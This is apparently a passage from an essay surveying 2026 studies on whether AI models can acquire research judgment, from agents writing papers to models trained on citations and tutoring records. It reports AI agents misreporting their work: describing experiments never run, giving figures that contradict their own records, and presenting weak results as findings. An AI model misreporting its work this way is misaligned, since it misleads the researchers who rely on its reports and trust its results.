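Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks that are easy to verify and on open-ended ones. They cite a study they carried out with others, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), which gave the central question of each of two unpublished papers to an AI agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. An agent is a model that can carry out a long series of actions, such as running experiments. Each agent had six days and $3,000 to spend on the model, plus computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as if they were reviewing for a leading conference.

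The agents did all the engineering without help, and their first ideas were close to those of the human researchers. But they tested those ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. Their papers scored two and one out of six, which meant clear rejection. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half the money unspent.

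The agents also had AI reviewers, which never accepted the papers and raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. So they had access to some of the necessary judgment but failed to act on it.

Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the work, and they had their own views on how to answer the question. A second test of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures, but stronger models have come out since. The study measured the gap only once, so it can't show that the gap is growing. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat such tests with newer models.

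AI agents with poor research judgment can also fabricate work or results. In *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026), scientists at US national laboratories each proposed an unpublished follow-up to their own work and listed the conditions a good paper would have to meet. Nine leading AI agents wrote 15 papers each. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted its own records.

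Those errors are hallucinations, and the integrity check caught them by comparing each paper with the evidence. Developers could therefore train agents to avoid them, much as they train models on mathematics, even if nobody can automatically check whether a paper is important.

In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested models' choice of research topics on a much larger scale. They gave six models the literature in four areas of computer science up to the end of 2025, had them write more than 90,000 research proposals, and compared these with the papers that human researchers published in 2026. As a benchmark, they measured how closely the human papers resembled one another. The proposals' similarity to the human papers was about 26% of that level in the literature they cited and 18% in their ideas.

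By this measure, human papers shared only 11–14% of their ideas with other human papers, so 18% of the human level is roughly two percentage points. Ideas that differ from other people's research are not necessarily worse, but when experts compared proposals and papers without knowing which were which, they gave the lowest marks to the proposals whose ideas no human paper shared. The models had apparently not found good ideas that everyone else had missed.

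The models often chose the same problems as human researchers, but rarely the same concrete ways of solving them. Part of the gap may exist because human researchers could also use papers published during 2026 and talk to colleagues, as Collins and Thorne would point out. Several of the models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, were also small and cheap, so the best current models might do better.

### Learning from what experts do

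A record of experts at work may contain knowledge that they would not think to mention. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) tested this with online mathematics lessons for young children. Each conversation ended with the child making a mistake. In one, a child said that someone who had four cookies and ate three had ten left. The records included an ordinary tutor's reply and the reply an expert teacher would have given, such as a suggestion to draw four cookies and erase three.

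Cho and colleagues gave GPT-4o 320 of these conversations and asked it to write a guide to how the experts think. They compared this guide with one that earlier researchers had built by interviewing four expert tutors. The earlier guide had three steps: identify the type of error, choose a strategy and decide on its purpose. GPT-4o's had eight, including acknowledging the child's effort at the start and asking the child to try again.

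Next, 456 people with no experience of tutoring mathematics each wrote replies to five mistakes, some with a guide and some without. GPT-4o scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and caring, and the researchers compared them with the experts' replies to the same mistakes.

| Guidance | Experts' average lead over novices, in points |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o's guide, written without the conversations | 0.48 |
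| Guide from expert interviews | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o's guide, written from the conversations | −0.09 |

Novices who used the guide GPT-4o wrote from the conversations scored about the same as experts. A guide that GPT-4o wrote without the conversations was no better than the interview guide, so the model had learned something from them. When GPT-4o wrote the replies itself, the guide from the conversations again worked better than the interview guide, by about a quarter of a point.

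The lessons it had learned were fairly modest. Novices' replies were more caring with the new guide than with the interview guide, but the improvement in usefulness was not statistically significant. About 60% of the replies that novices wrote with the new guide opened with a phrase such as "Great job" or "Good try". Even people who aren't expert teachers know to encourage a child. When the researchers instead gave GPT-4o general teaching tips from two university websites, its replies scored about as well overall as with its own guide, though they were less useful.

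The scoring also calls for caution. GPT-4o's replies scored about as high as the experts' even without a guide, so the scores may not capture much of what makes an expert good. Eight experienced tutors broadly agreed with GPT-4o's rankings, with a correlation of 0.71 overall but only 0.54 for usefulness. Nobody measured whether children learned more. Cho and colleagues also note that tutoring is easier to observe than work such as negotiation, and that an older, weaker model, Claude 3 Haiku, did not produce a helpful guide.

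Some expertise may leave too little trace in behaviour for any model to learn it. Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) argue in *Cognitive Dark Matter* that this is true of several mental abilities, including judging one's own knowledge and finding the best explanation for something. They propose also training models on recordings of brain activity, but this remains untested because the large datasets it would require do not yet exist. The success of models in mathematics suggests that feedback on results can sometimes make up for what a record of behaviour leaves out.

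### Learning from what experts approve

Experts also reveal their judgment by what they use. Physicists don't usually publish their reasons for ignoring a paper, but they don't cite it either. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) used citations as feedback from a whole scientific community. They collected about 720,000 pairs of papers, matched by field and date, in which one paper had many more citations than the other. They trained a model to read the two titles and summaries, reason about them and predict which paper had more citations, and rewarded correct predictions.

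This training raised the accuracy of a 30-billion-parameter model from 69.7% to 82.7%, slightly above the 81.6% that the much more powerful GPT-5.4 scored without it. The trained model also reached 83.1% on papers from 2025, although its training data ended in 2024. So it had learned, without anyone writing down the criteria, something about what researchers value that also applied to new work.

Citations are an imperfect guide to quality, because researchers also cite work that is fashionable, useful as a tool or wrong. A model trained this way would probably reject the fringe paper on gravitational waves, but it might also reject groundbreaking work by an unknown physicist. Its predictions of a paper's popularity also do not tell a user whether the paper's claims are true.

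Tong and colleagues then used the trained judge to reward another model for proposing better ideas. Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) did something similar in *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*. In both cases, the trained models' ideas scored higher than the original models' ideas, but these scores estimated the impact of ideas that nobody had carried out. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study also started with sensible ideas but failed at the work that followed.

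Direct feedback from experts would be more informative than citations. In that study, the original authors reviewed each paper and explained what was wrong with it, including unjustified choices of data. Such reviews could in principle become training data, but they take experts days to write, so the researchers could study only two papers.

### Listening to experts talk

Collins and Thorne accept that models may one day learn from the conversations they now miss. They imagine placing a model, which can already handle speech, in a community of physicists, where it could learn as Collins did. Collins spent 45 years among gravitational-wave physicists and came to understand much of their field. But he and Thorne think he still could not judge papers quite as the physicists do, because he had never trained in physics as a whole.

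They therefore think a model would need structured exposure, with general training in physics before it joined the specialists. Simply adding huge amounts of recorded speech could make matters worse, because experts control who takes part in their discussions, while speech from everywhere would mix their views with those of cranks and conspiracy theorists. The worry is reasonable, but developers already select and weight written sources and could do the same with recordings.

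Collins and Thorne have not yet tested any of this, but they hope to study the effects of adding speech. One useful experiment would be to train two copies of a model on the same physics papers, add recordings of the specialists' meetings for one of them, and see which copy better predicts the papers the specialists will ignore. Recorded talk might still leave things out. The scientists who copied the laser could have discussed it for hours without mentioning where the capacitor went, but a photograph of the laboratory would have shown it.
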